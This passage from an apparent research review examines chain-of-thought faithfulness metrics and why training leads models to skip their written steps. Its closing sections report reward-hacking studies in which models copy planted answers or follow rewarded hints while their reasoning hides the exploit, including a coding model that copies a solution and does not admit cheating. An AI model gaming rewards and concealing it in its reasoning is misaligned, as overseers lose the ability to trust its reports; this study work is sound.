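A perfectly stepwise model would thus show a gap of 44 percentage points in the INR and 45 in RIR1. Its IDS, which measures how far the answer probabilities move, would be about 48% lower on the shortcut set if every changed answer contributed equally. Wang, Alazali and Zhong report gaps in the same directions, assuming that they wrote "lower" by mistake for "higher" in their sentence about the INR. Therefore, only the size of the gaps, not their direction, could be evidence that shortcuts increase skip-step reasoning.

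The problem does not affect the paper's main results. In the original task, the last operation is addition or subtraction modulo 97, so a stepwise answer stays the same only if d′ equals d, which happens about 1% of the time.

### A correction and its limits

Suppose a model answers a share s of the questions by skipping the step and the rest by using it. Skip-step answers always survive the replacement, and stepwise answers survive at the baseline rate b from the table. Then INR = s + (1 − s) × b, which gives

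s = (INR − b) / (1 − b)

In an invented example, the raw scores are 0.60 on the shortcut set and 0.20 on the full set. The corrected scores are (0.60 − 0.518)/0.482, or about 0.17, and (0.20 − 0.077)/0.923, or about 0.13. The correction shrinks the gap from 0.40 to about 0.04. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 0.035, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

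If s is the same on both sets, the metric creates a gap of (1 − s) × 44 points. This gap is largest for a model that always uses its steps and zero for one that never does.

This may explain why the paper describes the INR both as large early in training and as rising only near the end. A model that had just learned to multiply from its written step would already score about 0.52 on the shortcut set and 0.08 on the full one. A later switch to skip-step reasoning would push both scores up. If the early scores levelled off near those two values, the early gap would come entirely from the metric. A clearly higher plateau on the shortcut set would suggest that the model was really skipping steps there.

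The correction assumes that the model handles each question entirely in one of two ways and that s does not depend on c, but either assumption could be false. A model might combine the question and the step, or become unsure when they conflict and change its answer to one that follows from neither. The correction would count that change as stepwise reasoning.

If s varies with c, the corrected score is an average that weights each value of c by 1 − b. On the shortcut set, about 65% of the weight goes to c = 2, which is hardly a shortcut, and 35% to c = 19. Questions with c = 0 get no weight. A stepwise model and a skip-step model both score 100% on them, so replacing d cannot distinguish the two. The published metrics therefore cannot be used to determine whether the model uses its step on questions where the shortcut is perfect.

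Changing c, the other number in the step, would distinguish a stepwise model from a skip-step model on those questions. If 33 × 0 became 33 × 5, the stepwise model would answer 13 and the skip-step model would answer 0. However, the training noise, as the paper describes it, never changes c. The model would therefore never have seen a step whose c differs from the question's, and its answer might be hard to interpret.

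### A comparison that could isolate the shortcut

Even if the scores were perfectly corrected, they would cover only one model and two sets of questions, both containing shortcut items. A cleaner test set would use only values of c that share no factor with 38, which are the 18 odd numbers other than 19. On these questions, every answer is equally likely whatever the value of c. If the replacement must also differ from the original d, a stepwise model scores exactly 0 on the INR.

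Matched pairs would help with the shortcut questions. One such pair is (7 − 12) × 19 and (7 − 12) × 5, with the 33 replaced by 20 in both steps. A stepwise model answers 0 and 24, while a skip-step model answers 19 and 13. Because both questions have the same bracket and replacement, any difference in how often the model follows the step has to come from c. With c = 19, the replacement must switch d from odd to even or the reverse to change the answer. With c = 0, no replacement for d changes the answer, which is a good reason to leave those questions out of the comparison instead of letting them dominate it.

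Neither change measures the effect of training on shortcuts. Adding a second model trained without 0 and 19 would help, but that model would also have fewer multiplications to learn. A fairer comparison would give both models 18 values of c. One would train on the 18 odd numbers other than 19, and the other on 16 of those plus 0 and 19. Testing both on the 16 shared values would show whether training on shortcuts had led the model with 0 and 19 to neglect its steps where no shortcut exists. The runs would need several random seeds, and at least one pair should use error-free data.

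### Accuracy as a confound in large models

A large language model's answers can also stay the same for reasons that have little to do with ignoring the chain of thought, although nobody can calculate a baseline for such a model by counting remainders.

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by the share of questions on which each model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Their 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers most often, and they took this to mean that both smaller and larger models were less faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the test on three families of open models and found a similar pattern in some of them. They then shuffled the answer options and asked again without a chain of thought. Some small models kept choosing the same letter whichever option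 it stood for, and this letter preference kept their answers the same with and without a chain of thought.

Bentham and colleagues divided the original score by how often a model chose the same answer letter after the options were shuffled, and much of the small models' apparent unfaithfulness disappeared. But more accurate models now looked less faithful, and the new score tracked accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before (an R² of 1 would be a perfect linear fit).

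There is an arithmetical reason to expect this correlation. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly without a chain and q with one, the two sets of correct answers must overlap on at least p + q − 1 of the questions. On ARC Easy, Lanham's model scored 96% both ways, so at least 92% of its answers had to agree, whether or not it relied on the chain. Very accurate models may also rely less on their chains, so the correlation does not prove that the score is wrong, but we cannot separate these explanations using the score alone.

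The result also depends on the form of the correction. Dividing the invented scores of 0.60 and 0.20 by their stepwise baselines, instead of using the formula above, would give about 1.16 and 2.60 and make the full set look worse. Bentham and colleagues normalise by a different baseline, but a ratio of this kind does not correspond to a fixed share of skipped steps.

The metrics look worse when compared with human judgments. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) uses the expert labels from FaithCoT-Bench. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is chance level. A baseline that labels every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful scored 0.696. A standard step-removal metric, which measures how much the answer's probability changes when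 individual steps are removed, scored 0.349, well below chance.

The metric did worst on correct answers, at 0.333. Among these, chains the experts called faithful had an average dependence score of 0.230, compared with 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas an invented justification may be so tightly coupled to its answer that removing a step disrupts the answer. The metric would then measure how tightly the text and answer are coupled. They found the same reversed pattern on chains where a hint had changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning, though that test also selects for such coupling.

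The human labels are not ground truth either. The experts probably knew which answers were wrong, which may partly explain why 69% of the chains they called unfaithful ended in wrong answers. In the released data, Angdembay and colleagues count 107 unfaithful chains among the 789 with correct answers, but the benchmark's paper reports 185 among 790.

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) avoided human judgment by building tasks whose output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place. On 3,066 labelled chains from ten models, most metrics were close to chance. The best metric for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, and a different metric was best for single steps, at 0.59. Such labels are more objective, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that they are tied to particular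 tasks and may not carry over to others.

### Intervening inside the model

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object to testing faithfulness by editing the chain. The model may recover a fact deleted from the text because the fact is still in its weights. They instead train the model to forget the content of one step, then ask it the question again without a chain. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. They also check that the model still answers unrelated questions as before, because otherwise the changed answer might only reflect general damage to the model.

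They treat their result as a lower bound. An unchanged answer may mean that the chain was unfaithful, that the forgetting failed, or that the model had another valid route to the answer. Shortcut questions provide such a route. A model that forgot that 7 − 12 is −5 would still answer (7 − 12) × 0 correctly, so moving the intervention into the weights does not remove the ambiguity.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain, then measured how far the answer's probability fell. Removing the same number of random other features had almost no effect, a measured baseline of the kind the INR lacks. But the features come from the position where the model gives its answer, so they might represent the answer more than the reasoning. A model that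 guessed 0 directly and wrote a chain ending in 0 could also have such features in common between the two answers.

### What intervention tests can still show

These criticisms apply more to some kinds of edit than to others. On the algebra problems of AQuA, Shen and colleagues compared several tests with their expert labels using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Inserting a mistake gave kappas from 0.11 to 0.54 across four models, while cutting the chain short gave −0.05 to 0.34. The mistake test agreed better with the labels on all four models, which suggests that changing a step's content is more informative than removing the step, at least on this dataset.

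Zaman and Srivastava criticize hint tests and recommend intervening on the chain as part of a wider set of tools. Their results are a good argument for testing what causes an answer instead of searching the chain for words, but an answer that stays the same after an intervention remains just as hard to interpret.

A changed answer can be much stronger evidence if researchers can predict the new answer. Suppose they change 33 × 5 to 20 × 5 and the model's answer moves from 13 to 24, as predicted. A model that skips steps would have stayed at 13, and a model that was merely confused by the edit would have been unlikely to answer 24.

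In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write a structured intermediate result, such as a marking rubric or a trace of a computer program, from which a fixed rule determines the final answer. Each edit to that result therefore implied one new correct answer. On a fact-checking task, the models' original answers matched their own intermediate results about 72% of the time, but answers matched both before and after an edit in only about 49% of cases. On average, the models could solve 82% of that task without the intermediate result, so they often had another way to reach a verdict.

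A fair score also has to reward a model for keeping its answer when the edit should not matter. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical chains of thought, does this by averaging the rate at which answers change after edits that should matter and the rate at which they stay the same after edits that should not. A model scores 0.5 if it always changes its answer or if it never changes it. In the arithmetic task, replacements that leave d × c unchanged would count as edits that should not matter, so a stepwise model would get credit for answers that the INR counts against it.

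Even when we know the right new answer, we can't tell from a wrong one why the model failed. A model may ignore an edited rubric, or it may try to add up the new marks and get the sum wrong. When Somov and colleagues let the models pass the intermediate result to an external tool that applied the rule, most of the failures disappeared. But the tool both did the calculation and removed the models' chance to answer directly from the question, so this result fits either explanation.

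## Why does training favour the shortcut over the written steps?

Training adjusts a language model's weights to raise the probability of the next token in the data. When that token is the answer, the model can predict it from the question or from the written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests faithfulness by whether the relevant information passes through the written steps, which ordinary training does not require. Training favours routes that predict the answer better and are easier to learn.

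Wang and colleagues measured this competition in their main experiments, which use modulus 97 and chains such as 5 × 8 − 12 → 40 − 12 → 28. Unlike their modulus-38 test, this task has no deliberate shortcut, so a model that skips the written step must calculate the answer from the question.

### How much noise it takes

The researchers varied how often random numbers replaced correct ones in the training chains. Question noise replaces one of the two multiplied numbers, and step noise replaces the first number of the written step. They trained separate models at four levels of question noise, from 0.01 to 0.5, and eight levels of step noise, from 0.001 to 0.9. Each model went through its 2 million training chains about 16 times.

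For each level of question noise, the non-flip rate (INR) and RIR1 stayed near 0 until the step noise reached a threshold, then rose steeply. Noisier questions made the models rely more on the step. (One sentence in the paper has question noise pushing models towards skipping, but the figure it refers to varies only the step noise, so this is probably a slip.)

If models simply used the more reliable source, the threshold would lie where the two kinds of noise are equal. Wang and colleagues found a higher threshold. Some models kept using the step even though the question would have predicted the answer slightly better, so reliability can't be the only factor.

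### The preference for the simpler rule

The proposed explanation is that training favours simple rules. Getting 28 from 40 − 12 takes one operation, while getting it from 5 × 8 − 12 takes two. On noise-free data, where both routes are equally accurate, the model used the written step, with an INR of 0.

To test this explanation, they used harder questions of the form (a + b) × c − d. The direct route took three operations, but only one remained after the written step. Models skipped the written step less often and tolerated more noise in it before they switched to the direct route.

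The result fits the explanation, but the researchers also reduced the modulus from 97 to 29. This cuts the number of possible pairs in a step from 9,409 to 841, which makes the step easier to learn for a reason unrelated to the question. The phases of training looked much the same with modulus 83 as with 97, but reducing it to 29 is a much larger change. A run with the harder question and the original modulus would have separated the two effects.

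In a more convincing control, the researchers swapped the question and the step in noise-free data, so that a chain would read 40 − 12 → 5 × 8 − 12 → 28. The model still relied on the shorter expression, which was now the question, and so skipped the written step even though that step was right next to the answer. A model can therefore learn to skip its steps from noise-free data if the question is simpler than the step.

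The evidence for this is that swapping the two expressions hardly changed the INR. The RIR1 of 1 in the swapped run means little, because almost any step the model writes will count as wrong, even a valid one. There are 96 ways to write 40 as a product modulo 97, and nothing in 40 − 12 indicates which one the dataset uses.

A dataset shortcut plausibly makes the direct route simpler in the same way, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. If every question with the word "refund" has the answer 0, a model can learn that one association instead of a calculation, and few written steps would be simpler to use. Training might then favour getting the answer directly from the question, even if all the written steps were correct. The direct route's advantage should be smaller in the modulus-38 task, because the written step repeats the number that reveals the answer. In (7 − 12) × 0 → 33 ×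 0, the 0 appears in both the question and the step.

### From stepwise to skip-step reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared finished models in the noise experiments, but they also followed single models through training. With question noise of 0.01 and step noise of 0.1, they found four phases. In the first 1,000 training steps or so, the model learned only the format, such as where the arrows go. Then it learned to calculate the answer from the written step, and its accuracy reached about 90%, the highest the step noise allows. In a mixed phase, it gave the expected answer when the question and the step agreed, but became highly uncertain when they didn't. Finally it switched to calculating from the question, and its accuracy rose to about 99%, the highest the question noise allows.

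Accuracy stayed flat in the mixed phase, so it cannot explain that phase on its own. Training minimises the loss, which for the answer is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A well-calibrated stepwise model gives 90% probability to the answer that follows from the step and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 96 numbers. Its loss is 0.9 × log(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log(96/0.1), or about 0.78. The table gives the same calculation for each phase. The losses and accuracies are calculated from the noise levels, not taken from the paper, and leave out the rare replacements that change nothing.

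| Behaviour | Prediction when question and step disagree | Accuracy | Loss on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | Mostly the step's answer | 90% | 0.78 |
| Mixed | All 97 numbers equally likely | 89% | 0.50 |
| Skip-step | Almost always the question's answer | 99% | 0.10 |
| Best possible | 91% the question's answer, 8% the step's | 99% | 0.04 |

The mixed phase lowers the loss by more than a third without improving accuracy, because the model is no longer confident in answers that are often wrong. To detect when the step disagrees with the question, the model has to compute the answer from each. Once it can do that, relying on the question instead of the step lowers the loss further. Wang and colleagues call the mixed phase "implicit self-verification" and found that the model's internal states distinguished consistent chains from inconsistent ones most sharply in this phase.

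The last row shows that a "skip-step" model can still use the step. Wang and colleagues report that this model's predictions converged to the best possible ones. A model with those predictions never changes its top answer when the step changes, so its INR is 1. But the step still affects its confidence. It is almost certain of its answer when the step agrees with the question, and it gives the step's answer a probability of about 8% when they disagree.

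The switch also depends on how training presents the chains. During training, the model predicts the answer after the step given in the dataset, not one it wrote itself. If that step contains a random number, a model that reasons stepwise is penalised for an error it did not make. If the model always wrote its own most probable step, that step would usually be correct, and the model could then reach high accuracy by stepwise reasoning.

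Other noise levels led to different end points. With question noise of 0.1 and step noise of 0.01, the model ended up stepwise. With both at 0.1, it was still in the mixed phase when training stopped. According to the main text, this is because combining the two sources gives the lowest loss. However, the appendix reports that the model's predictions were not the best possible, and suggests that it was stuck.

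A five-layer model went through the phases faster than the three-layer one, perhaps because extra layers make the direct calculation easier. Its INR fell and then returned to 1 between about 5,000 and 10,000 training steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that prolonged training on written chains may make models less faithful, but their results support this only where the written steps are noisy enough.

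### A gap that opens and closes

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch for up to 200,000 steps, on noise-free chains of thought about 1,000 invented entities. Each entity has a value for each of several attributes. In the comparison task, the model writes the values of k listed entities, then says which entity has the highest or lowest. In sorting, it puts all k entities in order. In intersection, it finds the one entity that meets k conditions, and in composition, it follows a chain of relations from one entity to another.

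All the models saw every individual fact during training, but 10% of the entities never appeared in the multi-step training questions. The test questions used only those entities, so memorising answers would not help. The table gives test accuracy for the runs with the most multi-step training data.

| Task | With written steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 3 entities | 96% | 91% |
| Sorting, 3 entities | 92% | 18% |
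| Sorting, 4 entities | 83% | 4% |
| Composition, 2 relations | 100% | 0% |
| Intersection, 2 conditions | 1% | 0% |

Pengmei and colleagues define the unfaithfulness gap as the accuracy of the final answer minus the accuracy of the full sequence, which counts as correct only if both the steps and the answer are correct. In comparison and sorting tasks, the gap began near zero, rose to a peak, then shrank as the steps and answers came to agree. With more entities, it peaked higher and closed later. They conclude that models find a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow the steps, and recommend training for longer so that the steps and answers agree.

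Some correct answers could come from guessing. The answer to a comparison question is always one of the listed entities, so a random pick is right 33% of the time with three entities and 20% with five. A model that had learned only to pick a listed entity would often be right after writing the wrong values. But guessing alone would make the gap smaller as the number of entities increased, and the researchers saw it get larger.

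A purely stepwise model can also produce a gap. Suppose Ana's value is 4, Ben's is 17 and Cleo's is 9, but the model writes 6, 17 and 9. It then picks Ben because 17 is the highest number it wrote, so the answer is correct even though the model used steps that contain an error. If one of the k written values is random and the rest are correct, the entity with the highest value stays the same with probability (k² − k + 2)/(k² + k), ignoring ties. This is 67% for three entities and 73% for five. Longer lists also give the model more chances to make an error. Both effects make the gap grow with k, as the researchers observed, even if the model uses no shortcut.

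The larger gap in sorting may come partly from the scoring rule. Pengmei and colleagues give partial credit on the answer for each entity in the right position, but require a perfect sequence for the full-sequence score. If the correct order is Ana, Cleo, Ben and the model writes Ana, Ben, Cleo, it scores one third for the answer and zero for the full sequence, even if all the values it wrote were correct. This adds to the gap, although the steps and answer may not conflict in the way that unfaithfulness implies. A random order of k entities would also earn an answer score of 1/k on average.

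The closing of the gap is also hard to interpret. The gap is the share of all chains that have wrong steps but a correct answer, which equals RIR1 multiplied by the share of chains with wrong steps. Suppose 40% of chains contain an error and half of those end in a correct answer. The gap is then 20 points. If later only 4% contain an error and half of those still end in a correct answer, the gap is 2 points. It has shrunk because the model has become better at writing steps, even though it is no more likely to use them.

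Pengmei and colleagues' other evidence only partly fills this gap. Their sorting results suggest that the written values matter, because models without them mostly failed on new entities. On the comparison task, the answer-only model did nearly as well as the model that wrote the values, so the latter might not need them. They also swapped internal states at single positions to see which ones affected the answer. They found a clear sequence of dependencies in composition, but no clear dependence on particular tokens in comparison and sorting with written steps.

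### Do noisy steps explain the disagreement?

Longer training reduced the use of written steps in Wang and colleagues' study but brought steps and answers into agreement in Pengmei and colleagues' study. An obvious explanation is that the first study used noisy steps and the second used clean ones. When the steps are noisy, a model can lower its loss by predicting the answer from the question instead, which gains it nothing when the steps are clean.

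The noise-free runs with modulus 97 support this, since those models still used their steps at the end of training. They are the closest thing to a direct test, because the task and architecture stayed the same and only the noise changed.

But noise may not be necessary to explain the result of Pengmei and colleagues, because their gap and the INR measure different things. If the final skip-step model of Wang and colleagues writes a wrong step about 10% of the time and still answers correctly, its gap is about 10 points. If the same model wrote only correct steps, its gap would be zero, even if it ignored them all. The two studies therefore may not disagree. Testing this would require taking the comparison models at several points in training and editing the values they write, raising a losing value above the winning one so that a stepwise model would have to change its answer.

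Clean training data also do not guarantee that steps and answers agree. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion parameters to write out the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then give a path through a 30 × 30 maze. Models trained on entirely correct records of these operations still produced invalid records before correct paths.

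The researchers then paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Models trained on these records were about as accurate as models trained on the correct ones, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. This fits the noise explanation, because a record from another maze doesn't help to find the path, so the model has to work from the question. The invalid records produced by models trained on clean data fit it less well. However, Valmeekam and colleagues compared the validity of records and paths, and a search record with a harmless error can still be followed by a correct path.

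*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026), a study of internal reasoning, gives another reason not to attribute everything to noise. The researchers used COCONUT, a method that gradually replaces written steps with internal states that nobody can read. The model had to decide which of two candidates could be reached through a network of stated connections. The researchers edited the connections so that the other candidate became correct, then checked whether the model changed its answer.

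During one part of training, accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Of the questions the model got right, the share on which it also followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. This happened without deliberately noisy training, so noise is not the only way accuracy can rise while a model becomes less sensitive to the facts that determine the answer. When the researchers delayed the move to fully internal reasoning, the fall also came later, which suggests that the loss of written steps mattered more than the length of training.

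Jin and colleagues also trained separate models on two versions of the same grade-school mathematics problems, one offering a choice between two answers and the other asking for a number. They then replaced all the internal reasoning states with random noise. As training went on, the noise changed fewer answers in the two-option version and more in the open-ended one. Having only two options may have let the model answer with less reasoning. However, the tests concern internal states, and written steps might behave differently.

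### Shortcuts inside the direct route

A model that skips its written steps might be calculating the answer internally or using a shortcut. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) show in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* that the training data can determine which. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch to answer problems of one to five steps in arithmetic modulo 23, without writing anything before the answer. A three-step problem might be x = 5 + 4, y = x − 2, z = 3 + y, with z as the answer.

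When the equations always came in order, the model learned to calculate one result after another in its internal states. It solved all test problems with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. When the researchers shuffled the equations, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%.

The errors showed that the model had instead learned to skip the variables and chain the numbers, as in 5 + 4 − 2 + 3 for the example above. This shortcut fails if the second equation is y = 2 − x, because subtracting x reverses its sign. On five-step problems in the normal order, the model trained on shuffled equations scored 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 5% or less when two or more did.

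A quarter of the equations after the first subtract a variable, so chaining alone should solve 75% of two-step problems and about 32% (0.75⁴) of five-step problems. The model solved 100% of two-step problems and 43% of five-step problems in the normal order, so it had learned to do more than chain numbers. Still, chaining works on most short problems, so it can lower the loss early in training, while tracking every variable is harder to learn.

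Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models from 2024 that answered without written steps. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both later equations subtracted a variable.

### Shortcuts that run through the written tokens

A model can also use the written text without reasoning. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a shortcut that arises from teacher-forcing, a training method in which the model is given the correct earlier tokens of an answer while it learns to predict the next one. Teacher-forcing is also why the arithmetic models were always given the dataset's step before they predicted the answer.

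The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, with d separate paths leading out from the centre. The model sees a shuffled list of connections and a goal at the end of one path, and must write that path from the centre outwards. Only the first move is difficult, because the model has to look ahead to find which path reaches the goal. After that, each node has only one outward connection, so the model can look up the next node from the one before it.

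During training, the correct first move is already in the text when the model predicts the second, so it can learn to look up connections without learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more about planning from the later nodes. It then has to learn the whole search from the first move alone, with no credit for partial progress.

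The models fitted the training data perfectly but solved only about 1/d of new graphs of the same shape, the rate expected from choosing one of the d paths at random. When the researchers supplied a random first move, most models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Changing the first node changes everything after it, so an intervention test would correctly show that these models depend heavily on the tokens already written, even though they only guess the first node.

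Bachmann and Nagarajan then removed the cheat by hiding the earlier answer tokens during training. Some models learned to plan on the easier graphs, but in most settings the models could not fit even the training data. Training models to write the path backwards worked much better, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. Each node on the way back from the goal has only one connection leading towards the centre, so the model has no difficult first move to guess.

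## Do large language models learn shortcuts from their training data?

A large language model first learns from a huge amount of text, unlike a small model trained from scratch on one task. Some words and answers are much more common than others in that text. Further training then usually rewards the model for correct final answers. Either stage could teach it to reach an answer without relying on the steps it writes.

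### Likely words and wrong letters

An early test of whether models favor frequent answers used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter words. The models wrote each decoded letter on its own line, then the whole word. Some words were common, such as "mariner", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

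The task makes unfaithful answers easy to spot, because the letters in the chain should spell the answer. Each row of the table gives GPT-4's results for 100 words. The last column gives the RIR1, calculated from the counts. In this task, it is the share of misspelt chains that still end in the right word.

| Words and shift | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Letters wrong, word wrong | RIR1 |
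|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 | 46% |
| Common, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 | 65% |
| Nonsense, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 | 1% |
| Nonsense, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 | 23% |

At shift 4, GPT-4 reached the correct answer despite a faulty chain almost half the time when the word was common, but almost never when it was nonsense. Its preference for likely words also caused errors. GPT-4 decoded all seven letters of a nonsense word correctly 21 times at shift 4, but in 14 of those 21 cases it then wrote a different word.

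GPT-4 still used the letters it wrote, but its answers also depended on how likely the resulting word was. A chain counts as wrong if even one letter is wrong, so a model that writes M, A, R, I, M, E, R and then answers "mariner" has used six correct letters to fix one wrong one. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about the level it reached with no reasoning, which was zero for most shifts.

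Shift 13 looks more like skip-step reasoning. People on internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, so GPT-4 had probably seen many examples. At this shift, GPT-4 gave the right answer after 19 of 84 faulty chains for nonsense words. A preference for likely words can't explain these correct answers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had also memorised how to get from the coded word directly to the answer.

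These models date from 2023 and 2024. No single word was a good guess in the test, so the test words contained no shortcut of their own. The study shows that word frequency in the original training text can make a model's answer differ from the one its written steps lead to. It does not show what happens when a model trains on a dataset whose answers are easy to guess.

### Why an outcome reward treats a guess like a derivation

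Much of a reasoning model's later training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer passes a check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This saves labor because nobody has to write or grade the reasoning.

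GRPO, a common training method, compares several responses to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a five-option question and two are correct. One contains sound reasoning, while the other contains several errors and reaches the right letter by chance. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.433. Both correct responses score about 1.73, and the six wrong ones score about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text in both correct responses, including the errors. If one of the wrong responses contains sound reasoning until an error in the last line, training lowers the probability of that reasoning too.

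Luck evens out over many questions, so the more successful habit wins. Let b be the share of questions a model gets right by guessing, q the share it gets right by working them out, and s how often it guesses. Its expected reward is

s × b + (1 − s) × q

This rises with s whenever b is greater than q. Blind guessing among five options has b = 0.2, so it helps only on questions the model would otherwise solve less than 20% of the time. If the prompt contains the answer, b is close to 1 and copying helps on almost every question.

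The same formula favours reasoning when answers are hard to guess, so outcome rewards don't necessarily make the written text irrelevant. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested this on models trained with such rewards, a method usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The researchers replaced each of 128 chains with five chains of similar length that the model had written for other questions. For every model tested, this made the original answer less probable on average.

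The text of the chain therefore affected these models' answers on average, though it may have made no difference on some questions. A chain written for another question also usually points to a different answer, so the fall in probability could come from that distraction as well as from the loss of the original steps.

### Problem numbers that contain the answer

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted a nearly perfect shortcut in Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers. They put the correct answer at the start of each problem, where it looks like the problem's number. For example, one prompt begins with "24." and asks how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, and the correct answer is 24. They disguised the answer because hints in real data are often implicit.

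The training set had 24,379 problems, and each correct answer earned a reward of 1. The prompt told the models to solve the question by themselves without cheating, but they learned to copy the number and failed when the researchers removed it or put in a wrong one.

The chains still looked like attempts to solve the problem. In one example, numbered "0.", a horse moves around a chessboard like a knight. It earns two carrots each time it lands on a black square and pays one carrot for every move. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, calculated that the horse would earn 128 carrots and pay 126, leaving 2. It then wrote that the horse could earn at most 0, because it would always pay more than it earned. Its final answer of 0 was correct but contradicted its own calculation.

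In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B and reported its accuracy on 440 test problems. They gave the model each problem twice, once with the correct answer as the problem number and once with a wrong answer. Only problems the model answers correctly both times count towards "true accuracy".

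| Training data | True accuracy | Accuracy with the answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Problems without the planted numbers | 48.4% | not reported |
| Problems with the numbers, after 10 training steps | 30.5% | 42.0% |
| Problems with the numbers, end of training | 5.7% | 67.9% |

After 10 steps, about 27% of the model's correct answers depended on the planted number. By the end, about 92% did. The reward kept improving, so someone who watched only the reward would have thought the model was getting better at mathematics.

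The fall from 48.4% to 5.7% probably overstates how much mathematical ability the model lost. A wrong number in the prompt misleads a model that has learned to copy it, so the model can fail a problem it could have solved with no number there. Wang, Joshi and colleagues did find failures when they removed the number, but true accuracy doesn't show whether the model lost the ability or just didn't use it.

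Copying also depends on how easy the shortcut is to use. Wang, Joshi and colleagues made the hint harder to use by replacing an answer such as 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. Qwen2.5-7B took longer to exploit hints that needed more operations, but its reward ended close to 1 in every version. When the hint required a calculation, the model had to write it out in its chain of thought, where a reader could notice it. Plain-number hints were the easiest to learn and the hardest to notice, because the model could use them without writing anything about them.

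A model can also learn a shortcut that covers only part of the dataset. In another run, only about 25% of the problems had the planted number, all of them from Big-Math's mathematical olympiad problems. The model still learned to use the number when it was present. This is closer to what might happen in practice, where a developer combines data from many sources and one of them has a leak.

The researchers also tried programming problems, with 896 in the training set. The prompt openly included a working solution, told the model not to use it and asked the model to say if it was cheating. In one published example, a trained model copied the solution but described an ordinary plan for writing the program and did not mention cheating. When Wang, Pham and colleagues repeated this setting, true accuracy was 36.5% after clean training and 16.2% after training with the solutions in the prompt.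 The model trained with the solutions passed 81.9% of the time when a solution was available.

### Rewards for following a wrong hint

All of those models were small. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which reports on the study by Chen and colleagues, describes a similar experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The researchers built several sets of multiple-choice questions in which the prompt hinted at a wrong option, for instance through a fragment of the grading code, and rewarded the model for choosing that option.

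The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the environments it mentioned the exploit in fewer than 2% of its chains of thought. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer came with a hint pointing to fish. The model wrote a long argument for fish and never mentioned the hint. In other chains, it reasoned towards the correct option, then switched to the rewarded one without giving a reason.

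In the formula above, b was 1 and q was close to 0, because a model that answered correctly from its own knowledge received no reward. This design makes the exploit easy to recognize, since a capable model has little other reason to keep choosing wrong answers. It also makes the setting less like an ordinary dataset, where the shortcut and the intended reasoning usually lead to the same answer.

It's harder to tell whether the training made the model less likely to mention the hints it used. In the same study's hint tests, which did not involve this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average. That is far above 2%, but the hints were different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The reward was the same whether or not the chain of thought mentioned the exploit, so it gave the model no incentive to mention it.

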